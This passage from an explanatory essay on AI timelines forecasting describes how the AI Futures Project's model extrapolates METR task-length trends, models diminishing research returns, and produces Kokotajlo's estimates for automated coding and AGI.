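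An earlier version of the AI Futures model contained a related mistake. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would keep improving twice as fast forever. The December 2025 version corrects this by making each improvement take more research than the last. Together with a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, this change made the median date for full automation of coding about two years later.

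The new model also estimates what happens once AI can do all AI research. If the systems then improved only in research taste, their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before in the median case, though successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Constant growth at g = 0.3 means a doubling every 2.3 years, so research becomes 16 times as fast in 9.2 years. If the first doubling took 2.3 years and each later one took 20% longer than the last, the same speedup would take 12.4 years. The full model gives faster growth than this because it also includes increases in computing power.

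For the next few years, the evidence better supports a modest increase in research speed than the steady growth assumed in the table. Benson-Tilsen expects AI to give at most a one-off doubling in the speed of the research that matters, which would shorten the wait for ten components in series from 50 years to 25. But Anthropic's figures cover only six months. If the share of research that Claude leads keeps rising towards 100%, Amdahl's law will no longer keep the total speed-up small.

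### Forecasting from a trend

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts a date without counting components. It starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and extends the trend to estimate when it will reach the level needed to fully automate coding. It then adjusts for changes in computing power, the number of researchers and the help that AI gives them.

The slope of a trend like this already reflects how much difference new inventions have made each year. The models that METR measured, for example, improved partly because developers found new methods, such as training models to reason. A forecaster can therefore extend the line without knowing N or r separately, but doing so assumes that such inventions will keep coming fast enough to sustain the trend, whether that takes two more or twenty.

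The developers chose this approach partly because they distrust the alternatives. They accept that questions about missing abilities, such as continual learning, are important, but say answering them always comes down to intuition. They guess that extending trends has a better record than intuition alone. Kokotajlo notes that people have spent a decade naming limits that deep learning then overcame. He takes two current limits, continual learning and data efficiency, more seriously, but isn't sure AI needs either to automate most AI research.

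A forecaster who uses a trend has to guess a threshold instead of a number of components. Kokotajlo doesn't know whether full automation of coding requires AI to complete tasks that take a person a month or tasks that take 100 years. If the length of task doubles every d months, the time needed to go from length h to length H is

d × log₂(H/h)

Suppose AI can now do tasks of 16 hours and the length doubles every four months. It would reach tasks of a working month, about 167 hours, in a little over a year, and tasks of a hundred working years, about 200,000 hours, in about four and a half years. Raising the threshold 1,200 times therefore adds less than three and a half years. The doubling rate matters more. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, his version of the model reaches full automation of coding in 2029 if the doublings get faster over time, and in 2034 if they don't.

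This robustness depends on the trend continuing. If METR's tasks don't require some essential ability, such as learning a job over several months, the line can keep rising while the component behind that ability is still missing. The forecast would then be right about the date of automated coding but wrong about AGI. A new approach could also change the trend's slope, and Kokotajlo wonders whether to model this as a fixed chance each year. That would bring something like r back into the forecast. In December 2025 his median for the automation of coding was 2030, but he gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.
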